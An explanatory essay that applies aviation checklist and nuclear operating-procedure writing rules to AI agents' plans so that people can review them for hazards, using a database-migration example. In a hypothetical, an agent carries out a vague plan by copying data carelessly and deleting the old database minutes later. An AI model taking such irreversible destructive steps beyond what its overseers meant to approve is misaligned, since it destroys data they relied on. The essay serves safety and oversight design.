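# Procedure-writing rules from aviation checklists and nuclear operating procedures, applied to AI plans that must be reviewed for hazards

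## Where the rules came from and what an AI plan is

A procedure is a written sequence of actions for carrying out a task, with the conditions under which each action applies. Airlines and nuclear power plants have developed rules for writing procedures. Each one should state what must be true before work starts, give one clear action per step, put the condition before the action, require a check of the result, and stop at set points until a named person approves continuing. Much of the written US guidance on these rules goes back to a handful of accidents between 1979 and 1989. AI systems now also write sequences of steps and show them to people before acting on them. The aviation and nuclear rules may make these plans easier to check for hazards.

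### Three airline accidents and a gap in the research

A checklist is a short list of important items that a crew uses either to carry them out or to confirm that it has done so. US regulations require every airline to provide approved check procedures for each type of aircraft, designed so that pilots need not rely on memory. Between August 1987 and September 1989, three US airliners attempted to take off with their controls wrongly set, although each crew had a checklist that should have caught the error.

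The first was Northwest Airlines Flight 255, which took off from Detroit on August 16, 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted. These movable panels on the rear and front edges of the wing give extra lift at low speed. The aircraft hit a light pole 2,760 feet beyond the runway and broke up, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) that the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, whose first item was the position of the flaps and slats. A warning system should have sounded but had no electrical power, and investigators could not establish why.

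Two experienced pilots skipped the whole taxi checklist after a change of runway interrupted their routine. The first officer normally lowered the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi, without having to tell the captain. That evening he had to copy down a new airport information broadcast and then check whether the aircraft was light enough for the shorter runway. By the time he finished, the aircraft was well past the point where he usually lowered the flaps, and the NTSB thought it likely that both men believed he had done it. The taxi checklist also lacked a clear starting signal. Crews run the "before start" list when the cabin door closes and the "before takeoff" list when they reach the line short of the runway. They could reasonably run the taxi list at any moment between the gate and the runway, and the printed card did not show whether they had completed it.

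Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth on August 31, 1988, after another takeoff without flaps or slats, and 14 people died. Investigators blamed the captain, the first officer and a failed takeoff warning system, according to a short item in the Los Angeles Times column *The Nation* (1989). They also faulted Delta for not revising its operating procedures, manuals and checklists.

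In the third accident, on September 20, 1989, USAir Flight 5050 began its takeoff from LaGuardia Airport in New York with the rudder trim, a setting that holds the rudder off center, turned fully to the left. The captain abandoned the takeoff too late, the Boeing 737 ran off the runway into Bowery Bay, and two passengers died. The crew had run the checklist this time, but one item, "stabilizer and trim", covered three separate indicators. The captain replied, "Stabilizer trim, I forgot the answer. Set for takeoff." The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* on the crash interprets his wording as a sign that he had looked only at the stabilizer. Airline rules did not require the first officer, who read out the item, to look at the rudder setting himself.

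Asaf Degani of the San Jose State University Foundation and Earl Wiener of the University of Miami later grouped the three crashes together in *Cockpit Checklists*, writing that the NTSB had named misuse of a checklist among the probable causes of each. That description fits Detroit exactly but LaGuardia more loosely. For LaGuardia, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to notice the trim and to take charge of the takeoff in time. It discussed the checklist in the body of the report but not in the statement of probable cause, and it also found that the crew could have flown the aircraft with the trim as it was.

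Wiener had testified at the public hearing on the Detroit crash that he knew of no human factors research (research on how people work with equipment and instructions) on checklist design, and had found none in his library. The NTSB then urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, to assemble a research group to find out whether any way of presenting a checklist improved performance. Degani and Wiener searched US and Western European databases and confirmed the gap. The gap was odd because the NTSB had asked for a review of airline checklists as early as 1969, after a Pan American Boeing 707 crashed on a takeoff without flaps. In an earlier report for NASA, *Human factors of flight-deck checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1991) remarked that the checklist had "escaped the scrutiny of the human factors profession" despite its standing as a foundation of cockpit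 safety.

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights, about 140 hours in all. They did not tell the pilots exactly what they were studying, and they took no notes in the cockpit. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched three databases of accidents and incidents. Their design guidelines therefore rest on close observation and expert judgment. They did not set out to produce statistical estimates, and they did not test checklist designs against each other.

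### Three Mile Island and the writer's guide

The nuclear industry had turned to the same subject a few years earlier. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the state of the plant, cut back the cooling water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, drew up an action plan in 1980. The part on procedures, as the NRC's *Task I.C* records, was meant to give greater assurance that the actions of plant staff would be "technically correct, explicit, and easily understood" in normal running as well as in accidents. According to NRC guidance from 1981, the plan found that emergency procedures had not dealt with the less severe but more probable emergencies and needed to be written using good human factors practice.

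The NRC published draft criteria for comment in June 1981 and the final version in 1982 as NUREG-0899, *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures*. NUREG is the label the commission puts on its technical reports. Control room operators follow an emergency operating procedure once plant readings have passed set safety limits. NUREG-0899 recommended that each plant have its own writer's guide, a document that fixes the wording, layout and structure every procedure at the site must follow. The guide was meant to give an operator under stress the same kind of sentence on every page, whoever had written it.

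NUREG-0899 was guidance, but a companion document, Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737, formally required plants to send the NRC a "procedures generation package" that included their writer's guide. The NRC's *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages* set out how NRC staff should judge these packages. The regulator therefore reviewed the rules for writing procedures as well as the procedures plants wrote under them. A company with thousands of AI-written plans and few people to read them could use the same arrangement.

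The commission estimated the benefits of better procedures, but these estimates are not evidence that the rules work. For the longer-term part of the program, its analysts assumed that upgraded procedures would cut the error rate of operations staff by 30%, a figure nobody had measured. On that assumption, the calculated frequency of a core melt at a pressurized water reactor, the most common US type, fell from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 reactor-years. The analysts put the cost of the upgrade at $456 million and assumed that the emergency procedures would account for about three quarters of the benefit. The figures in the NRC account explain why the work got priority.

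### Checklists and full procedures

The two industries use "checklist" for different things. A normal checklist covers a routine phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing. Most airlines treat it as a backup, with pilots setting up the aircraft from memory and then confirming the items against the list. Crews follow abnormal and emergency checklists to respond to failures such as an engine fire. A full procedure contains the actions in order, with the conditions for each, and suits work that is too long or too rare for anyone to remember. Emergency operating procedures are full procedures.

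A plan written by an AI system is closest to a full procedure. No one has already gone through the steps, so the plan can't be used to check that they were done, and the system that carries it out will have to make up anything the plan leaves out.

### AI plans and hazard review

An AI plan is the list of steps an AI system proposes to carry out, shown before it acts. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) call the plan an increasingly common design idiom in generative AI tools and say it is meant to let the user verify that the system has understood the request and will go about it correctly. Plans matter most here for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a database connection. An agent typically looks over the files or systems involved, writes out its steps, and waits for the user to approve the plan, ask for changes or refuse it. After approval,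 the agent starts work.

This means the reviewer has to judge an approach instead of a finished draft, and must imagine what each step will do once it runs. Ghosh and colleagues warn that people may accept plans uncritically when they look coherent and plausible. A language model can produce a coherent and plausible list of steps for almost anything, so these qualities are a poor guide to whether a plan is safe.

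The planner is the system that writes the plan, and the executor is the system that carries it out. They may be the same model, but some designs separate them and put a reviewer in between. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* argues for this kind of division in large and consequential tasks, rather than one opaque agent that does everything. In his scheme, independent mechanisms compare and evaluate competing plans, task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small increments, and separate monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. People make the choices, and AI systems help evaluate and explain the options. Drexler grants that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks. He has in mind projects on the scale of building a factory or developing a drug.

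The wording of a plan matters more when one model writes it and another carries it out. A model that carries out its own plan can fill gaps using context it didn't write down, but a separate executor or reviewer must rely on what is written. Even when the same model plans and acts, a human reviewer still has only the text.

A hazard review is a systematic search of a sequence of steps for ways it could cause harm, done before anyone runs the sequence. The reviewer goes through the steps in order, often using a fixed set of prompts called guide words, such as "omitted" or "out of order", and asks what would happen if the step went wrong in that way. The review produces a list of hazards, each tied to a step, which the planner can remove or guard against. Reviewing a plan for hazards is a narrower task than deciding whether it is a good idea, and it is separate from approval, since a manager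 can approve a plan without searching it for hazards.

### A plan that is hard to review

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer data to a new database. The agent is to copy two million customer records, switch the company's application over to the new database and delete the old one. Without instructions about format, an agent might write a plan like this invented one:

1. Set up the new customer database.
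2. Migrate the customer records (about 2 million).
3. Make sure the data looks good.
4. Update the application to use the new database.
5. Test everything and fix any issues.
6. Clean up the old database.

Nothing in these six lines is wrong, and a busy engineer might well approve them, but that approval would cover two very different ways of doing the work. In one, the agent stops the application from writing to the old database, copies the records, compares the two databases record by record, switches the application over, waits a week, confirms that a backup can be restored, asks the database's owner for permission and only then deletes the old database. In the other, it copies the records while customers are still changing their addresses, glances at ten rows, switches the application over, sees the home page load and deletes the old database four minutes later. All the changes customers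 made during the copying are lost, because the old database held the only complete record of them.

The reviewer cannot tell from line 2 whether the application keeps running during the copy, or which of the company's databases is the source. Line 3 gives no measure for "looks good", and the plan doesn't specify what happens if the data looks bad. Line 5 lets the agent "fix any issues", which could cover a change to almost any part of the system. Line 6 is the worst because it is the only step that nobody can undo, yet it has the mildest verb in the plan. "Clean up" might mean removing temporary files or destroying two million records, and the line includes no condition, waiting period or person who has to agree first.

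An experienced database engineer would raise most of these points unaided, but that takes skill and time, and the engineer would have to do it again for the next plan, which would be vague in different places. A required format would move part of this work to the planner. A less experienced reviewer, or a simple program, could then spot an empty backup field or a deletion step without a release.

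### What would count as feasible

Three measurements define what it means for a required format to make hazard review feasible. The first is the number of minutes a reviewer spends on each plan, compared with the number of plans that arrive in a day. The second is the share of hazards found, which an experimenter can measure only with plans whose hazards are already known, either because someone planted them or because a panel of experts agreed on them. The third is the number of false alarms, which are harmless points that the reviewer flags. For example, if a plan has eight hazards and the reviewer flags ten points, six of which are real hazards, the share found is 75% and there are four false alarms.

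None of these figures means much alone. A reviewer who flags every line will find every hazard but raise many false alarms, and one who approves everything will finish quickly but find nothing. People who keep seeing false alarms eventually stop reading the warnings. Hazards also differ in severity, so a review of the database plan that catches seven small problems but misses the early deletion has failed.

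The standard a plan must meet depends on how much damage the plan could do. Spending half an hour on a plan is reasonable before deleting two million customer records but excessive before renaming a file. A fair test of structured plans compares the same plan in loose and structured form, with the same reviewers and hazards. Even a good result wouldn't show that structure is enough to prevent harm, because the planner may fill the fields with guesses or the executor may depart from the plan.

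## Preconditions and unambiguous action steps

People who write nuclear procedures dealt with vague commands long before AI plans contained lines like "Clean up the old database". They standardized the parts of a step and restricted the words that can go into each part.

### The parts of a step

The US Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (DOE-STD-1029-92, 1992) gives detailed rules for operating, test and maintenance instructions at the department's facilities. Its basic unit is the action step, a command made of an action verb, a direct object and supporting information. In "Label the actuator disposal can with Identification Tag Form 45", the verb is "label", the object is the can, and the supporting information is which tag to use.

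Each action step starts with a verb in the present tense. The object appears under the name workers use, followed by its equipment number. Ideally, each piece of equipment has only one name. The department warns writers not to use synonyms for variety, because users may assume that a different word means a different thing.

US guidance is looser than the common rule of one action per step. The department lets a writer join several verbs that share an object, as in "Sign, date, and transmit completed form to Records Management". In a 1981 contract study for the NRC, *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures* (NUREG/CR-1999), Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay allowed up to three actions in one statement. NUREG-0899 left such wording to each plant's writer's guide.

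An AI plan needs the stricter rule of one action per step. If a step reads "copy, check and delete the customer table", the planner can't attach a condition to the deletion alone. If the agent stops partway through the step, it's also unclear which of the three actions it finished.

The Department of Energy has since canceled its guide, but sources give different dates. The Department of Energy's *Canceled DOE Standards* (2007) gives September 2001 as the date and "No longer needed" as the reason. EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, puts the cancellation in July 2015, when the department adopted two manuals from the Procedure Professionals Association, an industry working group. The Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2010), an order since amended, names the 2016 editions of those manuals for technical procedures. A newer order for sites under the Office of Nuclear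 Energy, the Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2025), requires "accurate, understandable" technical procedures but does not impose a writing standard.

The 1992 guide is therefore a historical document, but it remains useful because it gives reasons for many of its rules. Some of its methods are still used elsewhere. *Technical Procedures Writer's Guide*, by Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte at Sandia National Laboratories, gives procedure writers a set of defined action verbs and a list of common error traps.

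### Verb lists and tolerances

An appendix to the 1992 guide defines more than 150 verbs, some of which differ in small but important ways. "Check" means to compare something with a stated requirement without touching the equipment, while "ensure" means to confirm that something is so and to act if it isn't. An agent told to check that two tables match should report any difference, whereas one told to ensure that they match has permission to overwrite rows.

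Some verbs change meaning with their object. Closing a valve stops a fluid, but closing an electrical switch lets current flow. The Department of Energy calls "increase" almost meaningless unless the writer adds what to increase and by how much. It strongly recommends that each site draw up its own list of verbs, define each one precisely and use it consistently in all its procedures.

The department's list has no entry for "delete", "copy" or "migrate", so a software team would have to write its own. The team could define "copy" as writing a second set of records while leaving the source unchanged, and "move" as copying the records and then removing the source. It would leave "migrate" and "clean up" off the list because each can cover several actions. A simple program could then check the first word of each step and reject any verb not on the list.

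A list of verbs isn't enough on its own, however. The department's list includes "correct", "repair" and "establish", and defines "establish" as taking whatever actions are necessary to bring about the specified conditions. In an AI plan, a verb like that would give the agent nearly as much freedom as "fix any issues". Broad verbs need a narrow object and a stated limit, or the list should leave them out.

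The department also prefers "Drain the tank at 10 gallons/minute" to "Drain the tank slowly", and tells writers to avoid "approximately" for instrument readings. Values should have the same units and precision as the instrument display. A tolerance should appear as a range, such as 75 to 85°F, instead of 80 ± 5°F, because the second form makes the user do arithmetic, which raises the chance of error.

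Writing out the limits helps a person review a computer's plan, even though the computer can easily calculate them. Some quantities should have no tolerance. A copy of customer records, for example, should have no missing records, but an instruction to copy "about 2 million" could be met even if thousands were lost.

Vague steps were common in real emergency procedures. Fuchs and colleagues reviewed procedures from nine nuclear plants and found that five of the nine had actions not broken down into specific steps. Four did not give specific control positions and indicator values. One procedure included the step "Maintain adequate pressurizer pressure". The suggested replacement named two controllers to set to manual and gave a pressure for the set points. Fuchs and colleagues had to invent some of the technical details in their corrected examples because the originals did not contain them.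 A reviewer of a vague AI plan can likewise only guess at what is missing.

### Conditions for starting

An entry condition determines whether a procedure applies. Fuchs and colleagues printed a model emergency procedure from a nuclear waste plant in Idaho. Its entry condition was activation of the rapid shutdown system, shown by one or more flashing red indicators. An operator can see whether a light is flashing, but with a condition such as "when the plant is in difficulty", each operator would have to decide whether the procedure applied.

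Prerequisites are what must be true or complete before the main work begins. The Department of Energy puts them in their own section near the front of a procedure, covering planning, documents, special tools, worksite preparations, and approvals and notifications. Workers must obtain all permissions and give all notices before touching any equipment. In one example, before inspecting a diesel generator, the worker must verify that the room's fire protection system is in service and that two earlier sets of tests are complete.

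A condition can hold when work begins and fail an hour later, so the department moves an equipment check from the front section to the body of the procedure when the worker has to make it just before using the equipment. In the database plan, likewise, the agent's permission to read the old database can go at the front, since it is unlikely to change during the job. The condition that nobody is writing to the old database belongs immediately before the copying step, because a customer could write to it at any moment.

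### Warnings and cautions

In the department's terms, a warning concerns danger to people, a caution concerns damage to equipment or products, and a note gives other useful information. A warning or caution should describe the hazard, the consequence of ignoring it and any critical timing. It should appear immediately before the step it concerns and on the same page, because the user may forget it if it comes too early and may already have caused harm if it comes after the step.

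Warnings and cautions should not contain actions. The department wants them worded as statements, such as "Touching this wire will electrocute you!", so that users can tell them apart from commands. An action inside a caution has no step number and usually no box to tick. Someone working through the numbered steps under pressure can miss it, and so can a hazard reviewer or a program that applies each guide word to the numbered steps.

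All nine plants in the NRC study broke both rules. In one procedure, a note described a sign that the reactor core was not getting enough cooling. The note included an instruction to "take action" to remove more heat but didn't specify the action. Fuchs and colleagues replaced the note with numbered steps for reading an instrument and starting four named pumps.

The rule is harder to follow than it looks, and Fuchs and colleagues broke it themselves. Their corrected version of a misplaced caution gives commands, telling operators which signals to reset, which to leave alone, when to skip ahead, and not to perform the next step until an alarm sounds. The case was awkward because the operator had to keep working while waiting for the alarm, and such conditional instructions need their own form.

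The department also tells writers not to overuse warnings. An AI planner can easily add a caution to every step, which would make the one about deleting the old database easy to miss. A caution in an AI plan should name a specific loss, because "Proceed carefully" gives a reviewer nothing to check.

### The evidence for the rules

Most of these rules rest on expert judgment, with some support from experiment. Fuchs and colleagues took their approach from an Air Force project called Presentation of Information for Maintenance and Operations. Its rules covered sentence length and structure, controlled the use of verbs and names, and set a standard layout. The standard sentence was a command verb followed by a direct object. According to Fuchs and colleagues, the project found that applying such principles could reduce maintenance errors to nearly zero.

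That result is impressive, but it concerns maintenance work and a whole package of changes, so we can't tell from it how much the verb list contributed, or whether placing a caution after a step would have caused more errors. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledged that nobody in the nuclear industry had yet studied how particular kinds of error relate to operating procedures. They wanted to base writing rules on established research instead of expert opinion, although they also drew on their own long experience of writing procedures.

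The Department of Energy relied on a committee of its own staff, contractors and outside specialists. When its guide explains a rule, it usually gives an argument, like the one about arithmetic and tolerances. For warnings, however, the department cites an unnamed industry study that attributed a quarter of all "human performance events" to a failure to provide proper warnings or cautions. But the study reviewed incidents and did not compare procedures with and without warnings.

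The evidence supports these rules as reasonable defaults for AI plans, but it does not show that each one improves a hazard review. The Air Force work measured how well people carried out instructions, which is a different task from finding a hazard in a plan that someone else will carry out.

### How much detail, and for whom

Performing a procedure and reviewing it differ most clearly in how much detail they require. The department tells writers to match the detail to the training of the people who will do the work, and to give more for complex or rare tasks than for simple or frequent ones. It also tells them to exclude information that is useful only to reviewers. This makes sense in a control room, where extra text slows the operator down, but it makes the procedure harder to judge beforehand.

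The department gives reviewers a separate set of documents called the procedure basis. It records the research behind the procedure, including the safety analysis, drawings, operating limits and lessons from earlier incidents. Its stated uses include simplifying review and helping with fault analysis. The reviewer of a nuclear procedure can therefore look up why a step is there and what it depends on. An AI plan usually has no such documents, so if the plan leaves out "reviewer-only" information, the reviewer can't look it up elsewhere.

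Fuchs and colleagues proposed writing each procedure at two levels. Licensed operators would follow a short list of tasks, and each task would point to a page of detailed steps for trainees and for operators who had forgotten something. The detailed steps would also help examiners at the NRC, the nuclear regulator, judge whether a procedure was accurate and complete. The examiners had trouble evaluating general procedures because these stated objectives instead of precise actions.

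Their argument applies even more strongly to AI. A capable agent may need only "copy the customer table", because it can work out the database commands itself, but the reviewer needs to know which commands it will choose. The planner should therefore write enough for the reviewer to judge each step. A two-level plan could show one plain sentence per step with the exact command underneath. The reviewer could read the sentences first, then inspect the command under each step that changes or destroys data. Any mismatch between a sentence and its command would be a warning sign.

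### Preconditions and effects in planning languages

Computer scientists developed a similar structure for automated planning. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute described STRIPS, a program that planned the actions of a mobile robot. It represented the world as a set of facts. Each action had lists of its preconditions, the facts it added and the facts it deleted.

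An action can run in a state *s* only if all its preconditions are true in *s*. Running it removes the facts it makes false and adds the facts it makes true, so the new state is (*s* − deleted facts) ∪ added facts. A plan is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998 for a planning competition, gave researchers a common notation for such actions. The deletion step in the database plan might look like this:

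```
(:action delete-database
  :parameters (?old ?new - database)
  :precondition (and (available ?old)
                     (serves-app ?new)
                     (not (serves-app ?old))
                     (copy-compared ?old ?new)
                     (backup-restorable ?old)
                     (owner-released ?old))
  :effect (not (available ?old)))
```

Before the deletion, the old database must exist, and the application must be using the new one instead. Someone must have compared the copy with the original and shown that a backup can be restored, and the owner must have agreed to the deletion. The deletion's only effect is to make the old database unavailable.

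A program can check these conditions by starting with the facts that are true at the outset and applying each step in turn. In the original six-line plan, no step tests a backup or obtains the owner's agreement, so the program would stop at the deletion and list the unmet conditions. It could also look for an action that makes the old database available again and, if the planner has defined none, mark the deletion as irreversible within the plan.

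A PDDL precondition is a fact that is either true or false, whereas the Department of Energy counts both facts and tasks, such as obtaining a permit, as prerequisites in a nuclear procedure. Separating facts from tasks helps the reviewer, who can then ask which earlier step made each fact true.

The formal version can also miss changes that come from outside the plan. Basic STRIPS planning assumes that only the plan's actions change the world, and that each action changes only what its effects list. If a customer corrects an address halfway through the copying, the program would still treat the copy as complete, because no action in the plan had altered the old database. A formal check can find a missing backup test, but someone still has to ask who or what else could change the data.

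### Commands or keywords

Amazon has released Agent SOP, a format for giving AI agents reusable instructions. SOP stands for standard operating procedure, an organization's fixed procedure for a recurring task. A file in this format is ordinary text, with a list of parameters to fill in for each job, followed by steps with constraints under each one. The constraints use capitalized keywords, as in the invented examples "You MUST compare the row counts", "You SHOULD run the copy overnight" and "You MAY compress the backup".

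The keywords come from RFC 2119, a 1997 memo by Scott Bradner that defined them for use in internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD means an implementer may have good reasons to do otherwise in a particular case but must weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something truly optional. Bradner advised using these terms sparingly, where they are needed for systems to work together or to limit behavior that could cause harm.

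By contrast, the Department of Energy's guide calls for commands instead of sentences with "shall", "should", "must" or "will". According to the guide, requirements documents often use sentences such as "The manager shall approve the completed work order". "The valve should be shut" could be an order, a recommendation or a description of how the valve ought to look, whereas "Shut the valve" is an instruction to act now.

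Keywords are useful in an agent's standing instructions because the writer does not know in advance what each job will involve, so the text has to separate fixed limits from preferences. Commands are also poor at expressing prohibitions that apply throughout a task, such as never writing to the old database. The department puts some of these in a separate section on precautions and limitations, while MUST NOT lets the writer put the prohibition beside the step. The Agent SOP format also calls for a reason with each prohibition, which helps the agent and a human reader apply it to unexpected cases.

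SHOULD and MAY each leave the agent a choice, so a plan with four steps that use these words could run in as many as 16 ways. Before approving the plan, the reviewer would have to consider all of them or trust the agent to weigh the consequences well when it reaches each step.

A company could use the two styles in different documents, writing the standing procedure it gives the planner with keywords and requiring commands in the plan that comes back. The planner would settle each SHOULD and MAY before review. "You SHOULD run the copy overnight" would become "Start the copy at 01:00", and a planner that chose a daytime copy would have to show the reviewer that choice. Whether agents obey the keywords is a separate question that needs testing.

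### Two steps rewritten

Lines 2 and 6 of the original plan were "Migrate the customer records (about 2 million)" and "Clean up the old database". The table shows both lines rewritten with the parts described above. The names and figures are invented.

| Field | Copying the records | Deleting the old database | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The application is in read-only mode. `customers_old` has logged no writes for 5 minutes. | The application has used only `customers_new` for 7 days. A test restore of backup B-17 succeeded within the past 24 hours. The database owner has released this step. | Could this step start too early? |
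| Caution | Any change a customer makes during the copy will be missing from `customers_new`. | Deletion is permanent. Backup B-17 will be the only remaining copy of the original database. | What could the company lose, and could anyone get it back? |
| Action | Copy every row of the customer table from `customers_old` to `customers_new`. | Delete the database `customers_old` on server db-03. | What exactly will the agent do, and to what? |
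| Limits | 2,013,406 rows, with 0 missing. Duration 40 to 60 minutes. | One database. No backups. | How far may the action go? |
| Expected effect | `customers_new` contains all the rows. `customers_old` is unchanged. | `customers_old` no longer exists. `customers_new` and backup B-17 are unchanged. | What should be different afterward, and what should stay the same? |

The rewritten steps take much longer to read, which is a drawback for someone reviewing dozens of plans a day, but the extra time is worthwhile when a mistake could destroy customer data.

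A complete set of fields can still miss a hazard. Read-only mode stops the application from changing the old database, but a nightly billing program might write to it directly. Seeing no writes for five minutes in the afternoon would not reveal that. An engineer who knew about the billing program could spot the problem by reading the precondition, but an instruction that said only "Migrate the customer records" would have given them no reason to think of it.

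The precondition for copying also shows that the plan is missing a step. None of the original six lines puts the application into read-only mode, so the planner has to add a step that does so before copying can start.

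## Branch conditions and the order of steps

The rewritten copying step permits no missing rows, but the agent has no instructions for what to do if some are missing. The agent needs a branch condition, which is a test whose result decides which step comes next. Writer's guides set strict rules for wording these tests because a reader who misunderstands one may carry out the wrong steps without making any other mistake.

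### Six logic words

The Department of Energy allows six words for conditional steps. IF or WHEN introduces the condition, THEN introduces the action, AND and OR join conditions, and NOT negates a condition. Writers capitalize and underline these words, and start a new line for each condition and for the action.

After IF, the reader tests the condition and skips the action if it is false. WHEN is for an event the writer expects, so the reader waits for it, for example by letting the pressure stabilize before closing a valve. An agent told to act "WHEN the copy finishes" could wait forever if the copy has crashed. The plan should therefore set a maximum wait and include an action to take if that time runs out.

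In a conditional step, the condition comes before the action. *Techniques for Preparing Flowchart-Format Emergency Operating Procedures* (Barnes, Moore and colleagues, 1989), a study for the NRC, gives "Trip the turbine IF the reactor trips" as an example of incorrect wording. An operator in a hurry might shut down the turbine before reading the IF. This argument is weaker for an AI executor, because a language model receives the whole sentence before it acts. But the rule still helps the human reviewer, who can scan the left edge of a plan to see which steps are conditional.

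The Department of Energy bars "unless", "except", "but" and "only" from conditional steps. It gives no reason, but these words can make a step incomplete or ambiguous. "Delete the old database unless the counts differ" puts the action before the condition and doesn't say what to do if the counts differ. It also seems to permit deletion when the count itself has failed, since nobody has found a difference. "Delete the old database only if the counts match" forbids deletion when the counts don't match but doesn't clearly order it when they do.

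The department also prefers "IF the valve is open" to "IF the valve is NOT closed". In software, the two forms can differ in meaning as well as clarity. A copying job that has not failed may still be running, so "IF the copy has NOT failed" could let the agent continue with only half the records. "IF the copy's status is complete" prevents this.

### One sentence with two meanings

The department advises against using AND and OR in the same statement. Suppose a planner wrote this condition for the deletion step: "IF seven days have passed OR the owner has agreed AND a backup restores, THEN delete `customers_old`." This could mean that seven days passing is enough on its own, or that a backup must restore in every case.

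| A: seven days have passed | B: the owner has agreed | C: a backup restores | A OR (B AND C) | (A OR B) AND C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| Yes | Yes | No | **Delete** | **Keep** |
| Yes | No | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| Yes | No | No | **Delete** | **Keep** |
| No | Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| No | Yes | No | Keep | Keep |
| No | No | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| No | No | No | Keep | Keep |

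The two meanings give different results in two of the eight cases, when the week is over and no backup works. SQL, the usual language for database commands, groups AND before OR, so a program would delete the database in those cases. A manager who thought the sentence always required a backup would not have meant to approve that.

The department's corrected example still contains both words and separates them with only a comma and a line break. An agent that copies the text into another format could easily lose the line break. For three or more conditions, the department suggests a list under the words "all of the following". Such a list is safer, and it suits the deletion step, which should require the week, the owner's agreement and the backup together.

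*Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, by Ostrom, Hill and colleagues, reports that operators at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho, asked for IF and THEN to go on separate lines, and that the team writing their procedures agreed. This shows that operators preferred the layout, but not that it reduced their mistakes.

### Seven kinds of step

Steps also differ in their timing relative to one another. NUREG-0899, the NRC's 1982 guidance on emergency procedures, distinguishes the seven kinds of steps in the table. The right-hand column adapts them to AI plans.

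| Kind of step | How it works | What an AI plan must state |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The steps run in the written order. | The order, and any earlier result that a step needs |
| Nonsequential | The steps can run in any order. | Which steps may change places, and how the agent records each finished one |
| Equally acceptable | Any one of several actions will do. | Which action the agent will take |
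| Recurrent | An action or check repeats. | How often it repeats, what ends it, and the maximum number of attempts |
| Time-dependent | An action must finish by a deadline or last for a set time. | When the clock starts, when it stops, and what happens if the agent is late |
| Concurrent | Two or more actions run at once. | What performs each action, which data they share, and how they signal each other |
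| Diagnostic | The user works out what the situation is in order to choose a procedure. | The readings to take, where each result leads, and what to do if none fits |

Allowing steps to be reordered can give a reviewer much more to check. The Department of Energy's example of nonsequential steps is a note that allows the user to perform steps 1 through 7 in any order, and seven steps have 5,040 possible orders. The reviewer can ignore the order if no step changes anything that another step uses, so the planner should state that the steps are independent in this way and the reviewer should check it.

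An instruction to repeat steps needs a limit on the number of repeats. In the department's example of a timed sequence, the user writes down the starting time, adds 20 minutes and must finish four steps by then. A user who finishes late repeats the whole sequence, and the example sets no limit. A technician would presumably ask for help after a few failures, but an agent might keep trying indefinitely.

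The department also describes continuous steps, in which the user watches for a condition throughout part of a procedure and acts if it appears. The step "IF `customers_old` logs a write at any time during the copy, THEN stop the copy" would catch the nightly billing program, which the five-minute precondition for copying can miss.

### Procedures that don't depend on knowing the cause

Ostrom and colleagues report that NRC investigators found two faults in the procedures in use at the time of Three Mile Island. The procedures gave operators little help in working out what had gone wrong, and they dealt with specific events instead of restoring lost safety functions.

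In an event-oriented procedure, the operator first identifies the accident, such as a particular kind of pipe break, and then follows the instructions for it. Plants based these procedures on the single starting events listed in their safety analyses. *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that experience and simulator tests had exposed two weaknesses. Real accidents could involve combinations of failures that the analyses didn't list, and operators could misdiagnose a listed event.

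A function-oriented procedure starts from the functions that keep the plant safe, such as shutting down the nuclear reaction and removing heat. The operator checks each function and restores any that is failing, whatever the cause. Related approaches work from individual instrument readings, called symptoms, or from all the readings combined into a plant state. According to the trade publication NEI Magazine, the generic emergency procedures for boiling water reactors are symptom-based and not limited to accidents that analysts have modeled.

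This works because many different histories can require the same response. The IAEA points out that the number of plant states is finite if you count only the states that require different actions.

Event-oriented procedures usually work better than general ones when operators have identified the accident correctly, so many plants used both kinds. In one country, the operators followed event-oriented procedures while a technical adviser watched the plant's overall state and could order them to switch. Instructions from the two kinds can contradict each other, so the IAEA wanted any procedure for restoring a critical safety function to take priority over all others.

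Function-oriented procedures must still lead operators to a clear response. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, by Wood-Leaver and Associates, describes a way to examine this before an accident, using diagrams of possible accident sequences and the operators' actions in them.

An AI plan can also rest on a guessed cause. Suppose the new database has too few rows, and the agent assumes that a network fault dropped the last batch and copies it again. This is a quick repair if the guess is right, but otherwise the second copy could create duplicates that make the totals match while other customers are still missing.

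A plan based on the observed state would first protect what the company most needs to keep. If the counts differ, the agent keeps the application on the old database, deletes nothing, and sends a report to the database's owner. A reviewer can approve that response without knowing every reason the counts might differ. The agent can look for the cause afterward, when a wrong guess would do less damage.

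### How many paths must a reviewer read?

Each two-way branch can double the number of ways a plan might run. Ten independent branches produce 1,024 paths, which would take a reviewer about 17 hours to check at one minute per path. The Department of Energy strongly discourages sending users to other sections or procedures, partly because they may skip a warning or prerequisite on the way.

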